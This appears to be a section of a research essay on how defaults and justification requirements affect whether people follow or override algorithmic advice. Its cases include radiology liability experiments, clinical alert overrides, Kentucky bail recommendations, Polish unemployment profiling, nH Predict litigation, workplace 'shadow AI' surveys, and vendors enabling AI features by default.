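*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice, and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected it. Doctors are therefore safest when they follow standard advice and have the most to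 explain when they depart from it.

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2025) studied blame in radiology, where doctors already use AI to look for abnormalities in scans. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was sued by the patient. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

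| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the brain bleed case, support for the patient was 23 points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI than when the two had agreed. Agreeing with an AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist no clear protection, since the difference from using no AI was small enough to be chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that support for the patient fell from half to about a third when participants were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of the scans it cleared that did contain the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that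 a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, in the radiology trade press, reports that participants who were told error rates also judged radiologists less harshly when the AI had contradicted them.

A radiologist who knew these figures would have a selfish reason to report a possible bleed whenever the AI flagged one. Patients with nothing wrong would then have needless scans and perhaps treatment. Participants never judged a case like that, so the experiment measured the penalty for wrongly rejecting the AI's warning but not the penalty for wrongly accepting it, which could also be large.

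A 2026 experiment tested whether extra work gives a radiologist some protection from blame. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the first radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 53 percent for the second.

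Like the memo in the county office, the second reading takes time and produces evidence that the radiologist formed an independent view. A hospital that schedules only enough time for one reading leaves its radiologists with the quicker option of going along with the AI. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) quotes the worry that radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The experiment makes that worry plausible but doesn't test it, since its subjects were potential jurors, not radiologists. Real jurors also hear far more evidence than these participants read, and they argue with one another before deciding.

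### From one doctor's order to a hospital's purchase

These experiments show that burdens can change what individuals do, and in the medical trials the individuals were professionals making real decisions. None of the experiments randomised which AI tool an institution bought or which of two AI tools needed a memo. Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall University law professor and co-author of the 2026 experiment, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings are vital to hospitals deciding whether to buy an AI product. That is a reasonable view of what hospitals should consider, but no one in the experiment made a purchase.

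The verdicts could even discourage a hospital from buying AI. In the brain bleed case, 56 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who worked without AI, and 73 percent sided against one who contradicted an AI. A hospital that thought only about lawsuits might therefore do without the AI, or choose one that seldom flags anything. Once a hospital has installed the AI, however, fear of blame could encourage its radiologists to defer to it.

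Another difference is that a doctor writes a prescription in seconds, whereas a hospital may spend months choosing software. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a trivial advantage or none when people had longer to decide. A purchasing committee with a long timetable should therefore be less susceptible to defaults than a manager with forty open cases and a Monday deadline. But a large purchase doesn't reduce the work of writing the memo.

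The effect of a burden may also depend on which choice it favours. In all the medical trials, the researchers or the health system made it easier to do what experts already recommended: prescribe fewer antibiotics, use generics, refer dying patients to palliative care. Many of the doctors probably agreed with the aim and needed only a prompt. In AI purchasing, by contrast, the fear is that burdens push the people responsible towards a tool they believe is less safe. The Synthroid prescriptions suggest that some professionals will resist when they have a specific objection, but nearly four in five of those prescriptions still followed the default, even though overriding it took only one tick of a box.

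The findings should apply best to small choices that employees make alone and often, such as whether to dismiss a warning, approve an AI assistant's next step or open one chatbot instead of another. Employees at a hospital or agency make thousands of these choices for every contract it signs, and its software records many of them.

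## Records of who overrides software recommendations, and what explaining costs

Hospital prescribing systems hold the largest record of people overriding software advice. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, recommendations or risk scores for a particular patient. For example, it may warn a doctor who orders two drugs that interact badly. A doctor who overrides the warning often has to pick a reason from a menu or type one. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found that clinicians often override such alerts. These systems have therefore collected a great many reasons.

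### What people put in the reason box

At two Saudi hospitals, staff overrode about 95 percent of some 4.4 million medication alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted the reasons they chose from a menu of eleven.

| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| None | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
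| Typed explanation | Less than 0.5% |

The most common reason records only that a physician agreed, not why the danger didn't apply. The typed explanations were worse. Of roughly 13,500 entries, 68 percent were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the readable ones, such as "allowed by doctor", suggest that the person typing was passing on somebody else's decision and may not have known the reason for it. In the earlier arithmetic, j is close to zero when the box accepts "CCCC" or nothing at all.

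A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because some alerts are wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check a new patient's home medications but can go off before the pharmacists have finished their part of the work. Another, meant for hospital admissions, went off when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record. Dismissing either alert is sensible in these cases, and requiring a reason each time teaches people to type anything.

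Finding out whether overrides were justified requires reading the patients' charts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care practices affiliated with Harvard, found that providers accepted 40 percent of nearly 25,000 drug interaction alerts. Reviewers checked the charts for 496 overrides and judged about two thirds of them appropriate. The risks to patients from the other 158 included sharp falls in blood pressure (45 cases), a dangerous excess of serotonin (34) and damage to the heart (26). Thirty-seven providers, or about 60 percent, had inappropriately overridden three or more alerts.

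The reasons at these practices look far more respectable than the Saudi ones. The two most common, "will monitor as recommended" (44 percent) and "will adjust dose as recommended" (17 percent), are promises that a provider can make with one click. Checking whether the provider kept them requires looking later for the blood test or the new dose. Providers typed an explanation in only 18 cases, and in six of those they wrote that another provider had recommended the drug.

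Users responded in much the same way to a more recent alert, for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), they overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 88 percent of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In typed comments, some openly disagreed with the recommendation, complained about disrupted work or said the decision belonged to another physician. People who think the software is wrong may therefore be hard to find in the menu data, because they can end the interruption by choosing "will review chart" instead of stating their disagreement.

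These records are good evidence that a required reason can become an empty formality. They are weaker evidence that the formality does harm, since most of the overrides in the Harvard audit were sound regardless of which reason the provider selected. They also can't show how many more alerts clinicians would have dismissed if they had not been asked for a reason.

### Two words on the telephone

Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation just as easily, but many of them changed their decisions anyway. After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, telephones a judge, who sets the conditions of release within a few minutes. The officer adds up points from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and reports the risk as low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low-risk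 and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of this recommendation from that of the risk score, which judges could already hear before the law. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so they served as a comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent.

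Albright's other method compared only defendants near the cut-off. Those with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although they were about equally risky. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of that gap came from the difference between the labels "moderate" and "high", and some from prior felony convictions, which were more common above the line. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, which is a large effect given that only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

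The subtraction assumes that judges already heard the risk levels before June 2011, but the law also made considering them compulsory. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 81 percent of cases, and correcting for the other cases lowers the effect from 7.6 points to 6.2. Judges also became 14 or 15 points more lenient towards people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though they can't have learned much about these people from a "low risk" label.

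Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts blame. If a defendant commits a violent crime after release, a judge who followed a recommendation to release them can point to the legislature that wrote it, which a judge without a recommendation can't do. The recommendation therefore lowers s, the decider's share of the blame, for the recommended option. The effort of giving a reason can't have mattered much, because the reason took two words. Having to commit to a reason aloud may have mattered, but Albright's comparison can't isolate that effect, because the recommendation and the demand for a reason began on the same day and applied to the same defendants.

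The effect also varied by judge. The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected less political protection from following the recommendation. Other differences between the judges, such as experience, could also explain this pattern.

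Albright's data stop in mid-2013. An earlier study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared trends in bail decisions before and after the same law and followed the judges for longer. Stevenson found that releases without bail money rose by 13 points in the first months, but that more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Kentucky stopped using the original checklist in 2013, so part of the later decline may reflect the change of tool. Even so, Kentucky's judges drifted back while the law was still in force, unlike the clinicians in the antibiotic trial, who drifted back after the researchers removed the box.

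Local habit seems to have been stronger than the statewide rule. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly are a mixed bag* reports that in 2018 courts released people without financial conditions in 40 percent of cases statewide, 5 percent in McCracken County and 68 percent in Martin County. The counties' defendants differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) cites studies finding that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, had not reduced pretrial detention, partly because judges ignored it and kept requiring money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac also found that many judges in Virginia ignored risk tool recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*.

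Another Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail, so it didn't depend on judges choosing to follow a recommendation in each case. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the small rise in rearrests could have been chance. The two Kentucky policies covered different defendants, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

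### The Polish job-centre score

In Poland, job centre clerks mostly left the software's results unchanged. GISWatch reports that from 2014 to 2019, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk asked each person questions from a computer, each answer scored from 0 to 8, and the total decided the profile. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, cites one about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22. Profile I held 2 percent of the unemployed, profile II 65 percent and profile III 33 percent. People in profile III had little access to the job centres' main programmes.

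The Polish clerks could change a profile but rarely did. One possible psychological explanation is that people trust computers too much, and earlier research on such systems concentrated on limits of that kind. *How context matters* (2025), which studied these clerks, argues for looking at the setting as well, because the policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected whether staff could really oversee the algorithm.

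Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profile. This feature of the policy made it unusually safe for a clerk to accept the score, since nobody could make the clerk defend it. Changing the profile, however, was visibly the clerk's own decision. Niklas adds that the mechanism confused clerks as well as the unemployed, and it is hard to argue that a score is wrong without understanding where it came from.

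Some of those choices had been made out of the clerks' sight. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to backstage decisions during the algorithm's development. A clerk who assumed that the score applied the law was trusting a review that had not settled whether it did.

A low rate of changes is still ambiguous. Clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles. But they also ran the interviews, so a clerk who wanted a different result could have nudged someone towards a different answer without leaving an override in the records. If the clerks who disagreed most did this, counting overrides would miss them.

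### Nursing-home stays and nH Predict

In the American nursing-home case, the alleged pressure came from performance targets. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The company uses a tool called nH Predict when managing patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities after they leave hospital. Patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care it had agreed to cover.

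According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average across many patients, an employee could keep one patient longer but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. In either case, the burden would fall on anyone who thought the projection was too short.

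UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a care support tool that helps patients and care teams plan. According to the memorandum, the company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's information and decides.

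By the company's account, the formal burden protects the patient, because a coordinator can extend a stay alone but needs a doctor to deny one. The plaintiffs say the tool replaced the doctors. Even if the company describes its rules accurately, the target that STAT reported could make a coordinator reluctant to extend a stay. Approving more days would still require no memo, but it would hurt the coordinator's performance against the target. An outsider who read only the written procedure would not see that disincentive.

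The court has not decided who is right. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict. The documents may show whether staff had to justify departing from the tool's projections. The judge did not find that the company punished anyone or decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

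The order mentions a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That figure can't isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth's reviewers and software were introduced together. A better comparison may be with inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth also manages stays but the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. If denials rose just as much there, the software would be a less likely cause. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at those facilities, ruling them irrelevant to the claims.

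An earlier ruling dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims, leaving the question of whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In the latest step on record, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

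### Why the burden holds in some places and fades in others

In all of these systems, people could depart from the software's advice with little apparent burden. Saudi hospital staff did so nearly every time, and Polish clerks hardly ever did. Kentucky's judges began following the advice more often, then partly returned to their earlier practice. The settings differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a few of the differences probably matter.

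One difference between the two cases is whether the person had already decided when the software intervened. A doctor who sees a drug alert has already chosen the drug. Following the alert means reconsidering and perhaps finding a substitute, so it is quicker to override it and fill in the reason box. A Polish clerk had no decision to defend until the computer produced one, and keeping it was quickest. A heavy workload would therefore push the doctor towards overriding and the clerk towards complying. The doctor's position also fits Tetlock's point about prior commitment.

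Who receives the reason also matters. Anyone who types "CCCC" evidently doesn't expect it to be read. The pretrial officer in Kentucky heard the judge's reason by telephone, but a court employee is in a poor position to tell a judge that "flight risk" isn't good enough. By contrast, colleagues could read the notes in the antibiotic trial, where the prompt did reduce prescribing.

Managers can also put pressure on staff by counting how often they depart from the software's recommendations, without reading their reasons. If STAT's account of the 1 percent goal is right, even an excellent explanation from a coordinator for keeping a patient another week would not have changed the number of days counted. A count is probably harder to evade than a text box, but it treats justified and unjustified departures alike. At the Harvard practices, it would have penalised about two justified overrides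 for every unjustified one.

The effect of blame is harder to judge from these records. The mock-juror experiments suggest that a radiologist who wrongly contradicts an AI will be blamed, yet clinicians routinely override drug alerts. Most of those overrides harm nobody, and when one does, the doctor can point to a recorded promise to monitor the patient. Stevenson's figures fit two explanations for why Kentucky's judges went back to money bail. The judges may have found that the legislature's protection helped them little in an election, or they may have learned that nobody questioned the two words.

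A county that requires a memo for any AI tool that opens case files without requesting permission should expect something similar. The rule may work well in its first year, while managers are unsure what the reviewer will accept. Once they learn that the reviewer always accepts "needed to clear the backlog," writing the memo takes them a minute. The county could check for this by reading fifty memos in a row and counting how many give the same reason, but it would have to check the case files to find out whether the reason was true.

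## Surveys and interviews on unapproved AI at work

An employer's software can record what staff do inside it, but it does not record a caseworker typing a claimant's details into a chatbot on a personal phone. Much of the evidence on unapproved AI use therefore comes from asking staff about it, and they have reasons not to admit to it.

The most careful large survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), which covers more than 48,000 people, about 32,000 of them employees. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it, but University of Melbourne researchers ran it independently. Most of the other surveys come from companies with products or services to sell. *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) is by 1Password, which sells password software. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes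 a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace services, and IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes one by BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. MarketingProfs reports on a survey by Cybernews, a security news site.

| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | When | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 32,352 employees in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI users who had ever used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies | 44% |
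| 1Password | 1Password | 5,200 IT staff and other office workers in six countries | Published 2025 | People who had used AI applications their employer hadn't bought or approved | 27% |
| Cybernews | Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | August 2025 | People who use AI tools for work that their employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Lenovo | Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | People who use AI outside the IT department's oversight | One fifth to one third |
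| BlackFog | BlackFog | 2,000 employees at UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | Published January 2026 | People who use AI tools at work that their employer hasn't approved | 49% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the share of workers who use unapproved AI run from about a quarter to four fifths or more. Some of the difference comes from how the surveys worded their questions. In an earlier survey, 1Password found that 22 percent of employees admitted to "knowingly violating" company rules on generative AI. That leaves out people who didn't know the rule and people whose employer had none. Cybernews asked about tools the employer hadn't approved, which can include tools the employer never considered.

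The same survey answers can yield very different headline figures. In the Melbourne study, 44 percent of AI users had broken policy, including those who did so only rarely. The share who did so at least sometimes was 31 percent. Because 27 percent of employees never use AI at work, that is about 23 percent of all employees.

Differences in wording can't explain all of the variation between surveys. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. This is higher than Cybernews's 59 percent for unapproved tools, although secret use of a banned tool is a narrower category and should be less common. Similarly, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, while 1Password found that only 27 percent had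 ever used an unapproved AI application. Differences between the samples probably account for some of this. For example, more than a third of 1Password's respondents were IT or security professionals, and Lenovo surveyed only large organisations.

The highest figures come from sources other than surveys of workers. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that employees use personal AI tools for work at more than 90 percent of companies, while only 40 percent had bought subscriptions. A company can count towards the 90 percent even if most of its staff never use AI. The estimate of four fifths or more is one Australian manager's guess about a single organisation.

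Probably a quarter to a half of office workers used unapproved AI at work during the period these surveys cover. The true share may be higher, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys, as Gillespie and colleagues warn. It may be lower in hospitals and government agencies. In the Melbourne study, 43 to 47 percent of employees in government, healthcare and transport regularly used AI of any kind, compared with 72 to 85 percent in information technology, media and finance.

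### Permission from the boss

In BlackFog's survey, 63 percent of employees said it was acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company provided no approved option. Sixty percent thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines.

Some employees also have their manager's approval. Of the people in the Cybernews survey who used unapproved tools, 57 percent said their direct manager knew and supported it, and another 16 percent said their manager didn't care. BlackFog found that only 21 percent of employees expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" as long as the work got done on time. The two results are compatible, because a team leader may welcome a tool that the company's security department would forbid. An employee whose manager approves can expect to share the blame with the manager if something goes wrong. Even without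 a written memo, this lowers s, the decider's share of the blame for harm in the earlier model.

Senior staff seem especially willing to use unapproved tools. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports Cybernews's finding that 93 percent of executives and senior managers use them, as do 73 percent of managers and 62 percent of professionals. In BlackFog's survey, 69 percent of presidents and top executives said speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37 percent of administrative staff.

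Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) has since attributed that second result, with the same 69 percent for top executives and 37 percent for frontline staff, to a different company. That company, Teramind, makes monitoring software and surveyed 300 security leaders. It is hard to see how security leaders could have supplied a figure for the attitudes of frontline staff, so this shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

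The Melbourne study provides better evidence. It found that high earners were more likely to break AI policies, even after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI, but income explained only about 3 percent of the variation. According to TechCentral.ie, a report by the security company UpGuard found that middle managers and junior employees were the most likely to use shadow AI at all, while executives were the most likely to use it regularly.

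Senior staff use shadow AI at higher rates than junior staff. If paperwork were the main reason, we might expect the opposite, because an executive can presumably get a tool approved more easily than a clerk can. A difference in personal risk fits the pattern better, since few people can discipline an executive. Executives may also do more of the writing and summarising that chatbots are good at.

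### Interviews at Australian infrastructure operators

Interviews give a fuller account of why people go around the rules. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations that run critical infrastructure: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. The researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and had funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They used professional networks to recruit executives, senior managers and people who led work on technology, security or governance. They held one interview of 45 to 60 minutes per organisation between December 2025 and April 2026, and analysed the transcripts for recurring themes.

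Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people", and another said that anyone who denied having it was "probably dreaming". Staff mainly used chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and get help with code. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early and credited the block for its success. It may be right, but participants elsewhere warned that blocking pushes people onto personal devices, where the employer can't see what they do.

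Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify seven drivers: pressure to be productive, easy access to public tools, enthusiasm for AI among executives, poor internal data systems, gaps in the rules for approved technology, limited understanding of AI within the organisation, and slow planning and budgeting. They deliberately don't report how many participants mentioned each one, so the list can't show which mattered most.

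One participant said that an organisation with "five-year planning cycles" can't move fast enough to benefit from a new technology. Another worked to a four-year regulatory cycle and could miss an opportunity by failing to budget for it early. A third said that an approved tool "is going to cost money and that's the issue here". Some organisations tolerated shadow AI until they could supply an official tool. One expected to block public tools only after giving staff a company version.

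Most of these delays have more to do with money and planning than with having to give reasons. The closest parallel to the county's memo was at an organisation that had banned public tools after supplying an approved one. Anyone who wanted an exception had to get it formally approved, and someone had to accept the risk. This is a full justification burden, including the personal exposure, but the study doesn't report whether employees applied for exceptions or quietly went without them.

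Participants also had trouble saying where approval ended. One described people using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" for purposes that nobody had assessed. Others complained that vendors were "effectively turning [features] on" in software the organisation already used, sometimes with the reference to AI "embedded in small text". Employees needed no permission to start using these features, but the security team had to notice them and then make a case against them. One participant said this left the team "on the backfoot". The manager in the first county office was in the same position.

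These are mostly leaders' accounts of why other people break rules, although one participant admitted to using shadow AI for a technical report. Leaders may not know their employees' reasons. They also have an interest in describing the problem as manageable. One called the incidents "real benign stuff", while at another organisation the logs showed "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT". The study is therefore better evidence about how the approval systems work than about employees' reasoning.

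### What shadow IT already looked like

One participant called shadow AI "just a new variant of the same problem" that organisations have had with shadow IT. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues trace the problem through research from 2006 onwards on "feral systems", unofficial software that workers adopted because the official systems didn't meet their needs. In 1Password's survey, 52 percent of employees had downloaded work applications without IT approval, about twice the share who had used unapproved AI. Email was the only type of unapproved software more common than AI.

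The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that people who break rules often believe in those rules, and protect their self-image with excuses, such as that nobody gets hurt or that they had no choice. They called these excuses techniques of neutralisation. Siponen and Vance applied the idea to workplace computer security in 2010, and found that employees who accepted such excuses were more inclined to break their employer's security policy.

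Some answers in the AI surveys closely match excuses for breaking rules. The 63 percent who think unapproved use is acceptable when the company offers nothing are pleading necessity. According to TechCentral.ie, UpGuard found that people use unapproved tools because they think they know enough to manage the risks, which is close to saying that nobody will get hurt. But agreement with an excuse doesn't show that the excuse came before the behavior, since someone who has been pasting documents into a chatbot for a year has good reason to agree that it is acceptable.

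Shadow AI takes less effort from the employee than older shadow IT, which usually meant an application or system that the IT department could eventually find and list. It may involve only pasting a paragraph into a website, and the organisation may never be able to reconstruct how the answer influenced a report. Vendors can also add AI to software that the organisation approved years earlier, so an employee can end up using an unassessed tool without looking for one.

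### Unapproved tools with the same guardrails

An unapproved tool isn't necessarily less constrained. BlackFog found that 34 percent of employees use free versions of AI tools that their company has approved. These employees may get the same model, or a weaker one, with the same trained refusals. The main difference is in the institutional controls, since the company has no contract covering the data and can't see the conversation. The free version may also let the vendor train its models on what the employee types.

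Teramind reports that 67 percent of companies' AI activity runs through personal accounts on platforms the company already licenses. If so, most of the AI use that employers can't oversee involves products they have already chosen. But it also reports that 86 percent of organisations can't see how data moves to and from AI tools, so it is unclear how the report's security leaders could know the 67 percent figure.

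An approved tool can have fewer limits than an unapproved one. A public chatbot on a phone has access only to what the user gives it, whereas an approved assistant may be able to search the organisation's files. One of the Australian participants worried that AI could reveal a colleague's pay without the employee bypassing any access control. In the county example, the caseworker's chatbot has weaker data protection than the assistant that opens case files on its own, but the chatbot can't open those files.

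That advantage disappears if employees connect the unapproved tool to their employer's systems. Participants in the Australian study reported no unapproved agents (AI that carries out tasks on its own), and one said "It's just chat". But in BlackFog's survey, 51 percent of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT approval. Connecting a tool doesn't make it an agent, and the two samples come from different countries and industries. Still, the managers may have been wrong about what their staff were doing.

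These surveys therefore measure how many people avoid institutional controls and prior testing, but not how many choose a model that refuses less. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) asserts that employees often turn to shadow AI because it is "faster, easier, and less restrictive" than official tools. It offers no data on their reasons, and KPMG sells services for managing shadow AI.

### Burden, capability or simple availability

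Availability is the explanation for unapproved use with the most direct support. In Lenovo's survey, 22 percent of AI users said their employer gave them no AI tools, and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* attributes unapproved use to gaps in tools and training. In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of the employees who used AI used free public tools, while 42 percent used tools from their employer. If employees have a good chatbot on their phones and no AI tools from their employer, that is enough to explain why they use the chatbot.

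But availability can't fully explain shadow AI, because it often continues after an official tool is introduced. Several Australian organisations introduced Microsoft Copilot and found that some staff kept using public chatbots, particularly where they thought Copilot was less capable. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* likewise says that approved AI tools commonly fall short of what employees need. Both fit the capability explanation, though inertia is another possibility. One participant said that people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and that "the inertia of that has continued".

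The evidence that the burden of asking plays a role is more indirect. When 1Password asked people why they had downloaded applications without checking with IT, they mostly cited convenience and productivity, and only 4 percent said they hadn't known they needed to ask. Most apparently knew about the approval step and skipped it, which is what we would expect if asking was a burden. However, the question covered applications of every kind, and "convenient" could describe either avoiding a form or using a better product. People are also unreliable judges of their own motives, and "it makes me more productive" is a more respectable answer than "I didn't want to ask".

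In the Melbourne study, employees who used AI were most likely to report behaviour such as putting company information into public tools if their employer had banned generative AI (67 percent). The figure was 56 percent where a policy guided AI use and 33 percent where there was no policy. This comparison can't show that a ban makes anyone upload more, because the figures cover only employees who use AI. A ban presumably stops the more obedient employees from using it, leaving a higher share of users who ignore rules. Employers may also have introduced bans because their staff were already leaking information.

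Other results suggest that rules have only a modest effect on whether people use AI. Of the employees who never used it, 14 percent gave lack of approval as a reason, while 58 percent said that AI was unhelpful, unnecessary or not used in their work. Employees who reported stronger AI governance used AI slightly less often, but knowing how to use it predicted use far better. Not all employees want fewer restrictions. In Lenovo's survey, 70 percent said that stricter policies on AI use would reassure them.

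On balance, the data best support availability as the explanation for unapproved use, while capability helps explain why people keep using public tools after an official one arrives. But an employer may have no approved tool because nobody has completed the paperwork to get one, in which case the burden of justification contributes to the lack of availability. To separate the effects of burden and availability, researchers would need to ask employees whether they had requested a tool, what the request involved, and whether they stopped using the public one once their employer approved the request.

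## Company rollouts: settings switched on by default and approval prompts

The first county office got its AI assistant through software the county already paid for, without deciding to buy the assistant itself. Google and Microsoft have both brought AI into offices this way, and their customer notices record when it arrived and what an administrator had to do to block it.

Before 2025, a company that wanted Google's Gemini AI in its email and documents paid for it as an add-on to Google Workspace, so somebody had to justify the expense. On January 15, 2025, Google (2025) announced that its Business and Enterprise plans would include Gemini. Dischler (2025), Google's president of cloud applications, wrote that AI should be accessible to "every business and every employee, at an affordable price". Google also raised the price of Workspace, so customers that didn't want Gemini now paid for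 it anyway and could no longer save money by refusing it.

Refusing Gemini also took more effort than accepting it. Schoon reported in *Most Google Workspace admins can’t disable Gemini without talking to support* that many administrators couldn't find a setting to turn it off. Google offered the setting only on its Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus editions, although its support staff could apparently unlock it for other customers who asked.

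Administrators on most editions can control a newer function, Workspace Intelligence, which lets Gemini search a user's Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* lists each of these sources as on by default. Gemini can use only content that the user already has permission to view, but users may lose some features if a source is turned off. Google adds that sources that are optional now may become essential later, so an administrator who turns one off may eventually have more to explain to colleagues.

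Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can run on models from Anthropic, another AI company. Administrators who wanted those models used to have to opt in and accept Anthropic's own terms. On January 7, 2026, Microsoft brought the models under its own contract and turned them on by default for most commercial customers. Administrators had about a month's notice, and only those with the "global administrator" role can turn the models off. The switch changed an institutional control over which companies handle an organisation's data, but it did not change the models' trained refusals.

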